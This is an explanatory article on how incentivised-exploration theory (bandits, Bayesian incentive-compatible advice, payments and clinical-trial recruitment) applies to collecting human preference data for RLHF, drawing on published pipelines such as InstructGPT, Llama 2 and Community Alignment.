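# Paying raters to try diverse responses: incentivised exploration and the collection of preference data

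## Why preference data needs responses that nobody would choose to try

Preference data record which response a person judged better when comparing two or more responses to the same prompt. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these data to adjust a model's tone, its layout, how much it hedges, and how warmly it treats someone in distress. If people never see a certain kind of response, the data contain no judgments of it, so a model tuned on the data learns nothing from people about that kind of response.

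A response can go unseen because the model seldom produces it or because it looks unpromising. A person who wants a good answer now has little reason to ask for an odd one, even if the result would help everyone who comes later. Economists and computer scientists study this conflict under the name incentivised exploration. They look for ways to get self-interested people to try uncertain options when the party that wants the information can advise or pay them but cannot command them. They developed the theory for settings such as restaurant reviews and online shops. No study seems to have tested it on the collection of preference data, so applying its theorems there is an inference.

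### From a human judgement to a trained model

The usual way to use preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference data and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people will like a response. Finally, they train the language model further to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

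RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics. According to Lambert, preference data mainly supply what those two methods don't, which is style and subtle likes and dislikes that are hard to quantify.

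InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI described in 2022, is an old but clear example of these steps. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors. In the first step, contractors wrote good answers, and the researchers tuned GPT-3 on them. In the second, the researchers sampled between four and nine responses to each prompt from their models, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses yield 6 and nine yield 36. The researchers fitted the reward model to these comparisons, over some 33,000 prompts. In the third step, the language model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. The second and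 third steps can be repeated, each time with new comparisons of responses from the current best model.

Some developers fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the best-known method of this kind, direct preference optimisation, keeps the same assumption about how people choose between two responses. It also needs the same comparisons, so it does not solve the problem of missing ones.

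### What a comparison can teach

That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give response A the reward *a* and response B the reward *b*, and let *d* = *a* − *b*. The probability that a person prefers A is then a logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

If A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 1, then *d* = 2 and people should prefer A about 88% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%. Rewards of 103 and 101 also give 88%, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*. To fit a reward model, developers adjust it until the choices people made are as probable as possible. In the example, a choice of A adds 0.13 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.88) to the error that training is meant to reduce, while a choice of B adds 2.13 and pushes the two scores towards each other.

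Since only differences matter, a comparison provides no information about a quality that both responses share. Liu and colleagues analyse the simple case where the reward is a weighted sum of the response's features. Suppose one feature is whether the response offers religious consolation. If both responses in every pair are secular, the feature has the same value on both sides and cancels out in the subtraction. Its weight then has no effect on how likely the recorded choices are, so collecting more pairs of the same sort would not help to determine it. A large neural reward model will still score a religious response, but that score is extrapolated from other material.

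*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who type "I'm struggling with a loss". Some want an answer that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model hardly ever produces both kinds, asking people to choose between its responses won't reveal this difference, however many choices are collected.

This happens with real models and ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, showing them responses selected to express different values. They also gave the same prompts to 21 language models. People's preferences varied widely within each country, but the models' English responses leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, a range that matched only 41% of the human preference scores. On average across models, only 15% of sets of four sampled responses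 included at least one that leaned towards traditional values. More random sampling did not reliably help.

The researchers then tested how much this matters for training. They took the prompts of PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and varied only how the candidate responses were generated. With ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, fine-tuning a model towards a given set of values barely worked, and the tuned model beat the original only about half the time. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four responses representing diverse values, the tuned models won roughly 70–90% of the time. The models could clearly write the missing responses, but didn't by default. A language model, not a person, picked the preferred responses and graded the results, so the experiment measures what training can extract from a set of candidates, not how human raters would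 react to them. It is convincing on that narrower point because the same judge was used for every version of the data.

Common practice may make the gap worse. Developers try to collect comparisons on responses from the model they are training or its close relatives, because models write differently and, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, data from a closely related model make training more robust. As a result, kinds of response that the current model rarely writes will likely stay rare in the data, and each round of training towards high scores can make them rarer still. Choosing responses well also reduces the number of human choices needed. With the algorithm in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), fewer than 20,000 choices gave the same results as 200,000, though selecting informative responses was only one of three changes behind that gain.

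### The bandit problem

The general form of this difficulty, which mathematicians call the multi-armed bandit problem, is much older than language models. In each round, a decision-maker picks one of several options, called arms, and sees the reward it gives but not what the others would have given. The name refers to a gambler choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently. In preference data collection, an arm is a kind of response, or sometimes a whole model.

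Exploitation means picking the arm that looks best on the evidence so far, while exploration means trying another arm to learn about it. Exploration is necessary because, as Slivkins (2017) notes in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, an algorithm that only ever picks the first arm gathers no evidence about whether the second is better. The original application was medical trials, where the conflict is starkest because a patient who receives the less promising drug takes a risk and later patients benefit from what is learned.

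RLHF fits this frame fairly well. Ouyang and colleagues describe their training set-up as a bandit environment, in which a prompt arrives, the model responds and the episode ends with a single reward. One difference is that each preference judgement compares two or more arms and reveals only which is better.

An algorithm that makes every choice itself can benefit later from what it learns by exploring, but a person who chooses only once cannot. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) describes a stream of people who arrive one after another, each choosing for their own benefit. Whoever explores bears all of the downside, while the benefit is spread over many people in the future, so even those who look ahead would rather let someone else explore first.

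The theory calls each of these people an agent, meaning someone self-interested who picks the option that looks best to them now. The principal is the party that wants the information, which in preference-data collection is the collector, the organisation that gathers the data. An agent might be a user, who wants a good response for their own purposes and may also leave a judgement, or a paid rater, who earns money by judging responses and usually has no use for the responses themselves. The prior is a probability distribution describing what everybody believes about the arms before any data arrive.

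### Two styles of response

Our example from here on is a chatbot that can answer in a familiar style or an unfamiliar one. Each style has a fixed quality between 0 and 1 (a separate scale from the rewards above), which nobody knows at the start. The familiar style's quality is 0.3 or 0.9 with equal chance, for an average of 0.6. The unfamiliar style's quality is 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chance, for an average of 0.5. The two qualities are independent, and trying a style once reveals its quality exactly.

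A person who knows only these odds picks the familiar style, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. Suppose the result then becomes public, as it would in a review. There are four equally likely cases.

| Familiar style | Unfamiliar style | What people do after the first try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Everybody stays with the familiar style |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Everybody stays with the familiar style |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | The second person tries the unfamiliar style, and everybody after that keeps to it |
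| 0.3 | 0.1 | The second person tries the unfamiliar style, and everybody after that goes back |

So half the time nobody ever tries the unfamiliar style. Learning that the familiar style is worth 0.9 makes users less willing to try the other, because they would be giving up 0.9 for an expected 0.5. Users lose nothing, since 0.9 is the best that either style can offer, but the collector cannot tell the first row of the table from the second and has no data with which to teach a reward model the difference. If tastes vary as much as Zhang and colleagues found, the missing data matters, because a style that the average person can do without may be the one that some other group wants.

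With slightly different numbers, the users lose as well. If the familiar style is worth 0.6 for certain and the unfamiliar one is unchanged, again nobody tries the unfamiliar one. A person who did would give up 0.1 on average, but every later person would gain 0.15 on average, because half the time the unfamiliar style turns out to be worth 0.9, an improvement of 0.3. Even one later person makes the try worthwhile for the group, but the person who makes it still expects to lose by it. Slivkins gives the general rule that, when qualities are fixed as they are here, nobody ever picks the second arm once the first proves better than the second's average under the prior, however good the second may be.

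Real judgements are also noisy. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Noise is another way that users can get stuck with a worse option, and *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) describes the classic case. Suppose users approve of one style 70% of the time and of another 50%, each style has received one verdict, and from then on everybody picks the style with the higher average approval. With probability 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, the better style starts with a thumbs-down and the worse one with a thumbs-up. Nobody ever picks the better style again, because its average stays at zero while the worse style's average always stays above zero.

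The danger remains even with more initial data and less rigid people. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved that such failures occur for a wide range of short-sighted behaviour, including that of people who are modestly optimistic or pessimistic about what they have not tried. The 2026 paper examines whether it helps if each person makes several choices in a row, such as asking a chatbot for three drafts of a CV and keeping the best. It does when quality is fixed and a person with two tries cares only about the better result, because the first person then samples both styles and learns which is better. But if outcomes are random and each try takes a little effort, the group has a positive probability of giving up on the better of two arms, for any fixed number of tries per person.

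Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins point to earlier results showing exceptions, in which purely self-interested choices lead to learning that is almost as fast as possible, notably when the people or situations that come along are diverse enough. A chatbot's users are diverse, but it is unknown whether they are diverse in the way those results require. If they all receive responses from the same narrow range, their diversity will do little to speed up learning.

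The responses that Zhang and colleagues studied were already homogeneous when the models produced them, before any person chose between them. Their paid raters then picked the best of the four responses they were shown. Many applications now record users' preferences during everyday use, and these users look more like the agents in the theory of incentivised exploration. Does the collection of preference data face the problem of people not choosing to try unfamiliar responses, and can a collector advise or pay users to try them?

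## Establish who chooses the responses and who bears the cost of a bad one

Whether a collector has this problem depends on how people come to see the responses. The theory of incentivised exploration concerns someone who picks an option and cares how good it turns out to be. Many preference-data collections involve nobody like that, and a collector running one of them can set most of the theory aside. It is therefore worth settling three questions before thinking about priors or payments:

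- Who selects the response that the person sees?
- Does the person have to live with it, meaning that they need a good answer for some purpose of their own?
- What can they do instead? They might skip the item, leave, or use another model.

If people choose their own responses and need them to be good, unfamiliar responses can go untried, as in the example of the two styles. If the collector chooses and the person has no use for the answer, that reason for avoiding unfamiliar responses disappears. People's alternatives matter because a collector can only assign responses to people who stay. This checklist is inferred from the theory's assumptions, but a published description of a pipeline is usually enough to apply it.

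### Who chose the responses in the early pipelines

OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts for InstructGPT in a web interface for trying out its models, but contractors ranked the responses. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to infer what the customer probably wanted and to skip an item if the task was very unclear. The researchers chose the responses, sampling most of them from models tuned on example answers and some from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairs, so 33,000 prompts give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus any ties.

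The contractors' own tastes did not matter much either. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats InstructGPT as an example of "extension", a design in which raters stand in for the people building the system. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and tended not to hire applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

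The project also had to buy its initial data. Contractors wrote the example answers. They also wrote the earliest prompts, because training the first InstructGPT models required prompts phrased as instructions, which customers of the older GPT-3 seldom wrote. Once a model could follow instructions, customers supplied such prompts through ordinary use.

Anthropic's raters had more to do in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). These crowdworkers wrote their own messages, saw two responses at each turn, and chose one to continue the conversation. They picked the better response in the helpfulness task, but in the red-teaming task they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the worse one. Anthropic supplied the pairs, first from its initial models, then from samples that an early reward model scored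 highly, and finally from models it retrained roughly weekly on the new judgements. The published data contain about 166,000 comparisons, nearly three quarters of them on helpfulness.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's raters also wrote their own prompts, then chose between two responses. The responses came from two variants of the model, and the researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is, to make the responses differ more. The researchers preferred pairs to longer rankings because pairs let them collect a wider range of prompts. The comparisons arrived in weekly batches and eventually numbered 1,418,091.

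### What recent collectors disclose

Companies have published less about their main products since then. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) checked the public documents of six model families for answers to ten questions, such as where the prompts came from and how many comparisons there were. For GPT-4 and its successors, OpenAI disclosed nothing further about who the raters were or how it selected prompts. Anthropic disclosed that data-work platforms manage the people who select preferred outputs for Claude, but not how many comparisons they make. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its complete human preference data and the methods used to produce it. The best evidence therefore comes from datasets that companies released for others to use, and the same companies may collect data differently for their own products.

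NVIDIA released one such dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took prompts from two public collections of real users' chatbot conversations and had two models from a pool of 17 answer each one. Three to five raters judged each pair of answers independently. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions judged 40,476 pairs. The paper describes the pay policies of the two vendors that supplied the raters but gives no rates. Scale AI sets pay according to the project, the skills required and local living costs, and Translated pays its active raters at least their local minimum wage.

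Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues built after the experiments described earlier, is documented in more detail. It holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries, and the vendor paid them between $28 and $90 an hour depending on their country and education. Raters first judged responses to prompts the researchers had prepared, then wrote their own. Each conversation ran for two to four turns, with four responses to choose from at every turn. On the first turn, one was the model's ordinary response, and the researchers had the model write the other three together to represent diverse values. On later turns, the model wrote all four that way. Unlike OpenAI, Meta told raters to go by their personal opinions and ignore what the company might want.

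Academic projects can assign responses to raters just as tightly. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' responses are, selected 15 distinct responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts and collected 25 ratings of each response, 18,750 in total. It recruited raters through the online platform Prolific, and they could choose to do several sessions.

### Why a rater with an assigned pair needs no persuading

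In all these pipelines, the researchers chose which responses the raters saw. The raters were paid for their judgments even if the responses were of no use to them.

That changes the calculation in the two-style example. A user's payoff is the quality of the response, so trying the unfamiliar style means accepting an expected 0.5 when 0.6 is available. A paid rater's payoff is roughly

wage − effort of reading and judging

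and the quality of the response does not appear in it. The rater may firmly believe that the unfamiliar style is worse and still have no reason to avoid it, since a poor response costs them only the time and effort of judging it. The collector can put one response in each style on the screen and get a comparison on the first day.

The initial-exploration barrier arises when advice alone cannot produce the first samples of an option, or can do so only after impractically many rounds. It does not arise in its standard form when a paid rater judges an assigned pair, because the collector has already made the choice that advice is supposed to influence.

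This suggests that the gaps in existing data come from how responses are generated rather than how raters are paid. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could show their raters whatever they liked, but they mostly sampled from their own current models. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary sampling misses kinds of response that many people want. A collector that chooses what its raters see should therefore look first at how it generates responses, because paying raters more to look at the same narrow range won't widen it.

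Assignment costs money. Lambert puts a small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with deliveries spread over six weeks. Another drawback is that raters judge responses to other people's prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeller who reads only the prompt may misjudge what its writer wanted, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the people in their survey might have used different criteria for their own prompts. Having people judge responses to their own prompts would help, but Lambert notes that it is an open question whether this also rewards models for flattering them.

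These people need a reason to judge carefully and honestly, but that is a separate problem from getting them to look at an unfamiliar response.

### Choices that paid raters still make

Raters who can influence which responses they see still don't need the best one, but they may prefer responses that are quick, easy or pleasant to judge. Unfamiliar responses may be none of these.

The choice of task is the simplest case. Bai and colleagues warned their red-teamers that they might encounter upsetting material and frequently invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. This was considerate, since a bad response could upset a rater as well as take up their time. But if the people who found certain material most upsetting were the most likely to switch, the data would contain fewer of their judgements about it. The published dataset has far fewer comparisons on harmlessness than on helpfulness,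 but that could equally be because Anthropic asked for fewer.

Raters can also influence their data by skipping items. InstructGPT's raters were told to skip a task if it was very unclear, which left them some discretion, and raters paid by the item have a reason to skip anything slow. Suppose a response in an unfamiliar style takes one minute longer to judge. At the Community Alignment rates, that minute is worth between about $0.47 and $1.50. An hourly wage covers the extra minute, but a rater on a fixed fee per item works it unpaid and would do better to skip to something easier.

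Wang and colleagues limited this discretion with a detailed list of reasons for flagging an item and leaving it unrated, but the list creates other gaps. Raters had to flag any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, including a question from someone who feels depressed or suicidal. The researchers also dropped pairs on which raters disagreed strongly, partly because this suggested the task was too subjective. Both rules may be sensible for a general dataset, but they would leave little data for a collector who wants to know how people like a model to respond to distress, regardless of what raters were willing to try.

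Conversations give raters more influence, because a choice at one turn can determine what they see at the next. In PRISM, the dataset whose prompts Zhang and colleagues reused, the first turn offered responses from a range of models, but the rater's preferred model then supplied every candidate for the rest of the conversation. A style that loses on the first turn is therefore not compared again in that conversation. This is much closer to the theory, in which a person chooses an arm, though a rater who picks the response they like best is only doing their job.

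In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, American participants picked the model's ordinary response, one of four on offer, 61% of the time, while participants in India picked it 35% of the time. If each choice had also fixed the style of all the responses that followed, most of the later data from the United States would have been in the ordinary style. The Community Alignment design avoids this by generating four new, deliberately varied responses at every turn after the first.

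The choice of response also shaped what Anthropic's red-teaming data covered, even though the raters were following a rule they had no say in. They always continued from the more harmful response, so the conversations got worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues chose this rule to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but concluded that it was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

A collector could go further and let raters pick which of several drafts to judge. None of the pipelines above does this, but the feature would be easy to add to an interface, perhaps to keep raters interested. However, a rater paid the same fee for every draft would have good reason to pick the shortest and most familiar ones. It seems better for the collector to choose the drafts, unless the aim is to study what raters choose.

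### When people decide only whether to take part

Clinical trials combine features of both situations. The trial assigns the treatment, as a collector assigns responses to a paid rater, but the patient bears the consequences and can refuse to join. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015) cited patient recruitment as one motivation for the theory but called the application "highly idealized". Li and Slivkins (2022) modelled this application in *Incentivizing Participation in Clinical Trials*.

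In their model, patients never learn which treatment they received and see no results from the trial while it is running. They do know how the trial assigns treatments. They join if the expected value of the treatment they will be given is at least as high as that of the best-looking treatment they could choose on their own:

expected value of joining ≥ expected value of the best outside option

Suppose a chatbot company runs a trial like this with the two styles. A user who stays out picks the familiar style and expects 0.6. If the company assigns styles by coin toss, a user who joins expects (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55, so a user who cares only about answer quality should refuse.

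Li and Slivkins solve this with a short warm-up stage, whose results the trial keeps to itself. In the main stage, the trial picks a treatment at random with probability ε and otherwise gives the one that did better in the warm-up. Say the warm-up has revealed the quality of both styles. The better of the two is worth 0.9 in three of the four equally likely cases and 0.3 in the other, so its average is 0.75. The value of joining is now

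(1 − ε) × 0.75 + ε × 0.55

which is at least 0.6 as long as ε is no more than 0.75. The company can give three quarters of its participants a random style, even though the same people would have turned down a trial that did nothing else. They accept because the remaining quarter of assignments is so much better than what they could pick for themselves.

Experimentation continues even after the warm-up has revealed which style is better. Participants assume that each treatment stays equally effective throughout the trial, but Li and Slivkins want estimates that hold even if this is wrong. A collector would have a similar reason to continue, since a warm-up cannot cover every kind of prompt or person.

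Real outcomes are noisy, so the company needs a longer warm-up and a more cautious main stage. Suppose a quality of 0.9 means that 90% of users are satisfied. For this example, Li and Slivkins's formula gives a warm-up of about 6,600 tries of each style, after which the company can safely use an ε of 0.375, half the ideal value. With 20,000 people in the main stage, the root-mean-square error in each style's satisfaction rate would be at most 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1 point if the company could choose everyone's style by coin toss. The warm-up figure is a worst-case guarantee and is probably far higher than necessary when the possible qualities are so far apart.

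The trial can sometimes get its warm-up data by the methods of incentivised exploration, but Li and Slivkins point out that it can also pay volunteers, as medical trials commonly do. The number of volunteers needed doesn't grow with the size of the main stage, so paying a fixed number of them can support a trial of any length. This suggests that a collector with both paid raters and users could have the raters judge the first unfamiliar responses and the users supply the larger body of data later. That is an inference, and it assumes that raters' judgements predict what users will find good. There is some reason to doubt this, because raters and users are in different situations.

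The outside option matters as much as the trial's design. If users can get an expected 0.7 from a rival's chatbot, the condition in the example allows an ε of at most 0.25. If they can get 0.8, no assignment rule will attract them without some other inducement, because even getting the better style every time would give them only 0.75. Recruitment is easier when people can get a treatment only by joining the trial, and a company could use early access to a new model in the same way.

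A chatbot fits the model less well than a pill. Patients cannot tell which treatment they received, but users can read the response in front of them and ask for another, so they repeatedly decide whether to take part. Users can also discuss the responses in public, which makes it harder to keep the warm-up results private. Li and Slivkins say that the power to hide information and commit to a policy is quite plausible in clinical trials but can be problematic in many other settings.

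If one type of patient stays away, a trial's estimates are likely to suffer from selection bias, so Li and Slivkins's model requires that joining be worthwhile for every type. Zhang and colleagues had trouble with participation even with paid raters and assigned responses. Their vendor could usually invite people in the right proportions, but some groups were less likely to complete the work, and assigning varied responses would not have captured the opinions of people who never finished. In India, 69% of the raters were men. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. The researchers ran a second wave aimed at groups that the first had missed, and afterwards selected balanced subsets of the data.

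The table applies the three questions to these designs. It also includes *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a public platform where users chat with two unnamed models and vote for one, and the ordinary case of a user who picks a style. The last column is an inference from the theory.

| Design | Who selects the responses? | Does the person live with the result? | What can they do instead? | Is there an incentive to avoid unfamiliar responses? |
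|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | Researchers | No | Skip very unclear tasks | Little, unless skipping saves effort |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues | Researchers | No | Flag items for listed reasons | Little |
| *Artificial Hivemind* | Researchers | No | Do fewer sessions | Little |
| *Llama 2* | Researchers, for prompts that raters write | Usually not | Write a different prompt | Little |
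| Red-teaming, Bai and colleagues | Researchers, but each choice shapes the next turn | Only through exposure to upsetting material | Switch to the helpfulness task | Yes, if the material is unpleasant |
| PRISM | Researchers at first, then the rater's first choice fixes the model | Usually not | Prefer another model on the first turn | Some, after the first turn |
| Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | Researchers, with new variety at every turn | Perhaps, for prompts they write themselves | Drop out | Little, but who takes part matters |
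| *Chatbot Arena* | The platform | Yes, if they bring a real question | Leave or use another chatbot | Yes, through the decision to take part |
| Clinical trial, Li and Slivkins | The trial | Yes | Refuse and choose a treatment themselves | Yes, through the decision to take part |
| Chatbot user who picks a style | The user | Yes | Pick the familiar style or use another chatbot | Yes, in the standard form |

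## Check whether advice alone can get people to try an unfamiliar option

A collector whose users pick their own style of response has the standard problem, and advice is the cheapest remedy. The chatbot could suggest a style at the start of a conversation and leave the choice to the user. Advice may also distort the data less than money does. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis point out in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* that payments appeal most to people who need them, and that volunteers who enjoy experimenting are not typical either.

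Advice can work because the collector has seen earlier users' results and the next user has not, so a suggestion might reflect something in those results that the user would want to know.

### The model, round by round

Kremer, Mansour and Perry introduced the model in 2014 for two arms whose quality a single try reveals exactly, as in our two-style example. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis extended it to noisy results and more arms. Before anyone arrives, the collector commits to a rule for choosing its messages. Everybody knows this rule and shares the same prior. Each round then has four steps:

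1. The collector looks at all the earlier results and sends a message to the next person.
2. The person reads the message and picks the arm that looks best to them.
3. They receive a reward between 0 and 1, which on average equals the arm's quality.
4. The collector sees the choice and the reward, but later people do not.

The person knows their place in line and never returns. For a chatbot, the reward would be the user's satisfaction with the response, which the collector learns only if the user reports it honestly. Each user would report on only one response, so to get comparisons the collector would have to show the user a second response afterwards or compare reports across users.

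Advice is Bayesian incentive-compatible (BIC) if a rational person does best to follow it. Formally, whenever the collector recommends arm *a*, every other arm *b* must satisfy

E[quality of *a* − quality of *b* | the advice is *a*, and everyone earlier followed theirs] ≥ 0

The condition after the vertical bar matters most. A person who hears "try the unfamiliar style" has to infer what the collector could have seen to give that advice. Slivkins assumes that an undecided person picks the familiar arm, so the advantage must be strictly positive when the advice is to try the unfamiliar one.

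In this model, a bare recommendation persuades people as well as statistics or extracts from reviews would. The collector can take any scheme of messages and replace each message with the name of the arm that the person would have picked after reading it. Every message that led to the unfamiliar arm did so by making that arm look better. Someone who hears only "unfamiliar" knows that one of those messages lies behind it. The arm's expected advantage is then an average of the positive advantages under those messages, so it is also positive and the person makes the same choice. This argument requires the collector to predict how each person would react to each message, so *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) adds the condition that people are alike.

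### Why it fails to show everyone everything

If a collector instead publishes every result and lets people choose for themselves, the unfamiliar style may go untried, as the two-style example showed. Slivkins gives a general result, due to Mark Sellke, that the chance of nobody ever trying the second arm is at least the gap between the two prior means, even when rewards are noisy.

The proof follows one number, *Z*, which is the expected advantage of the first arm given the results so far. It starts at the prior gap, here 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. New results push *Z* up or down, but not in a direction that anyone could have predicted, so its average over all possible histories stays at 0.1. (Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.) This remains true if we stop following each history as soon as somebody picks the second arm. In the histories that stop this way, *Z* is zero or negative,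 since otherwise that person would have picked the first arm. The remaining histories must bring the average up to 0.1, and *Z* can never be more than 1. Therefore

0.1 = average of *Z* ≤ P(nobody ever tries the second arm) × 1

In the two-style example, *Z* moves to −0.2 if the familiar style turns out to be worth 0.3, and to 0.4 if it is worth 0.9. These two values average 0.1, as they should. The actual chance of failure is 50%, so the guaranteed minimum of 10% can be far too optimistic.

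Slivkins also shows that when the arms' qualities are independent and could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, this makes the total reward people miss by not using the best arm grow in proportion to the number of people. If a good bandit algorithm could choose for them, the missed reward would grow roughly with the square root of that number, so a hundred times as many people would miss only about ten times as much.

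### The best advice for the second person

Suppose the first person has tried the familiar style and only the collector knows the result. If the collector reports the result, the second person tries the unfamiliar style with probability 0.5. The collector can raise this probability by always recommending the unfamiliar style when the familiar one is worth 0.3, and sometimes recommending it when the familiar one is worth 0.9.

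Imagine 100 such collections. In 50 of them the familiar style is worth 0.3, and the collector recommends the unfamiliar one every time. In the other 50 it does so 25 times. Someone who hears this recommendation knows that they are in one of 75 collections, where the familiar style is worth on average

(50 × 0.3 + 25 × 0.9) / 75 = 0.5

That is also the unfamiliar style's average, so the person is indifferent. If the collector recommends the unfamiliar style slightly less often than 25 times in 50, the person prefers to follow the advice. The probability that the second person tries the unfamiliar style can therefore get arbitrarily close to 0.75 but cannot reach it.

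No other message can do better than this. The second person's estimate of the familiar style, averaged over every message they might hear, must equal the prior mean of 0.6. They will try the unfamiliar style only if their estimate of the familiar one is below 0.5, and otherwise that estimate can be at most 0.9. If *p* is the probability that they try the unfamiliar style, then 0.5*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) must be more than 0.6, so *p* must be less than 0.75.

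The extra exploration leaves the second person worse off. If the collector told them the truth, they would receive 0.7 on average, because they would keep the familiar style when it was worth 0.9. With the best advice they receive barely more than 0.6, which is what they would get by ignoring the collector. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis regard this floor as a guarantee of fairness, since nobody who follows BIC advice expects to do worse than they would on the prior alone. But the collector uses nearly all the value of what it knows for exploration instead of passing it on to the second person.

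In this example the third person can finish the job. About 25 of the 100 collections still have no data on the unfamiliar style. In another 25, the familiar style was worth 0.3 and the unfamiliar one has turned out to be worth 0.9, so recommending it gains the third person 0.6. Recommending it in the 25 untested collections costs them 0.4 on average. If the collector gives the same advice in both cases, following it is worth

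(25 × 0.6 − 25 × 0.4) / 50 = 0.1

and a rational person follows it. Three people are enough to try both styles in every case. Real verdicts are noisy, so a real collection would need many more.

### Hiding exploration among good advice

When results are noisy, Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis hide a little exploration among a lot of useful advice. With a small probability ε, the collector recommends the arm it wants someone to try. Otherwise, it recommends the arm that looks best on its data. The person cannot tell which kind of recommendation they have received.

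Let *G* be the unfamiliar arm's expected advantage given the collector's data, and let E[*G*; *G* > 0] be the average of *G* when every negative value counts as zero. Slivkins proves that the advice is BIC as long as

ε < ⅓ × E[*G*; *G* > 0]

In the two-style example, *G* is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 half the time and 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 the other half. Counting the negative value as zero gives an average of 0.1, so the collector can safely explore with probability just under 1 in 30.

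The proof compares the good recommendations of the unfamiliar arm with the bad ones. The honest part of the scheme recommends the arm only when *G* is positive, which contributes (1 − ε) × 0.1. In the worst case, the exploring part recommends it only when *G* is negative, which subtracts ε × 0.2. The total is positive for any ε below 1/3. Slivkins's formula is ten times stricter here because it replaces some quantities with their largest possible values, which gives a simple rule that works for any prior. If exploring means recommending the unfamiliar arm every time, the true limit is 1/2, and the scheme is then the same as the best advice above.

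At 1 in 30, the second person's chance of trying the unfamiliar style is only about 0.52, but the method works in far more situations. The collector recommends the familiar arm to the first few people, who would have picked it anyway, and then explores with probability ε in every round, using any bandit algorithm to choose what to explore. The collector needs to check the bound only once, at the start of this second stage, because further data never lower E[*G*; *G* > 0]. With one explorer in every thirty people, however, learning takes about thirty times as long as it would if the collector could give orders. Later versions increase ε as data accumulate. Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, needs no separate step to hide exploration once it starts with enough samples.

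The exploring part can search for something other than the best arm. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis give the example of a planner who wants to identify the worst options. That should suit anyone collecting preference data, since a reward model also has to learn which responses people dislike.

### When no advice can work

Some options are beyond the reach of advice. Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, give a test for arms with independent qualities, which they call pairwise non-dominance. Advice can get someone to try arm *i* only if, for every other arm *j*,

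P(quality of *j* < prior mean of *i*) > 0

They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient, apart from some mild technical requirements. The two-style example meets it, because half the time the familiar style is worth 0.3, which is below the unfamiliar style's mean of 0.5.

Suppose instead that the familiar style is worth 0.55 or 0.65 with equal chance, so its mean is still 0.6. The unfamiliar style is still worth 0.1 or 0.9, so half the time it is better by at least 0.25. Yet no advice will get anyone to try it. Until somebody does, the collector has results only for the familiar style, and at worst these show that it is worth 0.55. The first person advised to try the unfamiliar style can work this out and will refuse, since 0.55 is more than the unfamiliar style's mean of 0.5. Everyone after them is in the same position. Advice fails for the same reason in the earlier example,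 where the familiar style was worth 0.6 for certain.

If the arms' qualities are related, the collector has to check whether any results from the familiar arm could make the other one look better. Slivkins describes a case where none could, because the difference between the two arms is independent of the familiar arm's quality. This may be common in preference data, since many of the changes a developer wants to test are additions to a familiar style. Suppose the addition is a short summary at the end, which users expect to be a slight nuisance. The collector can't learn whether people would like the summary from results gathered without it, however many there are. In such cases, the collector will probably need payments or assigned raters.

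### How easily good advice breaks down

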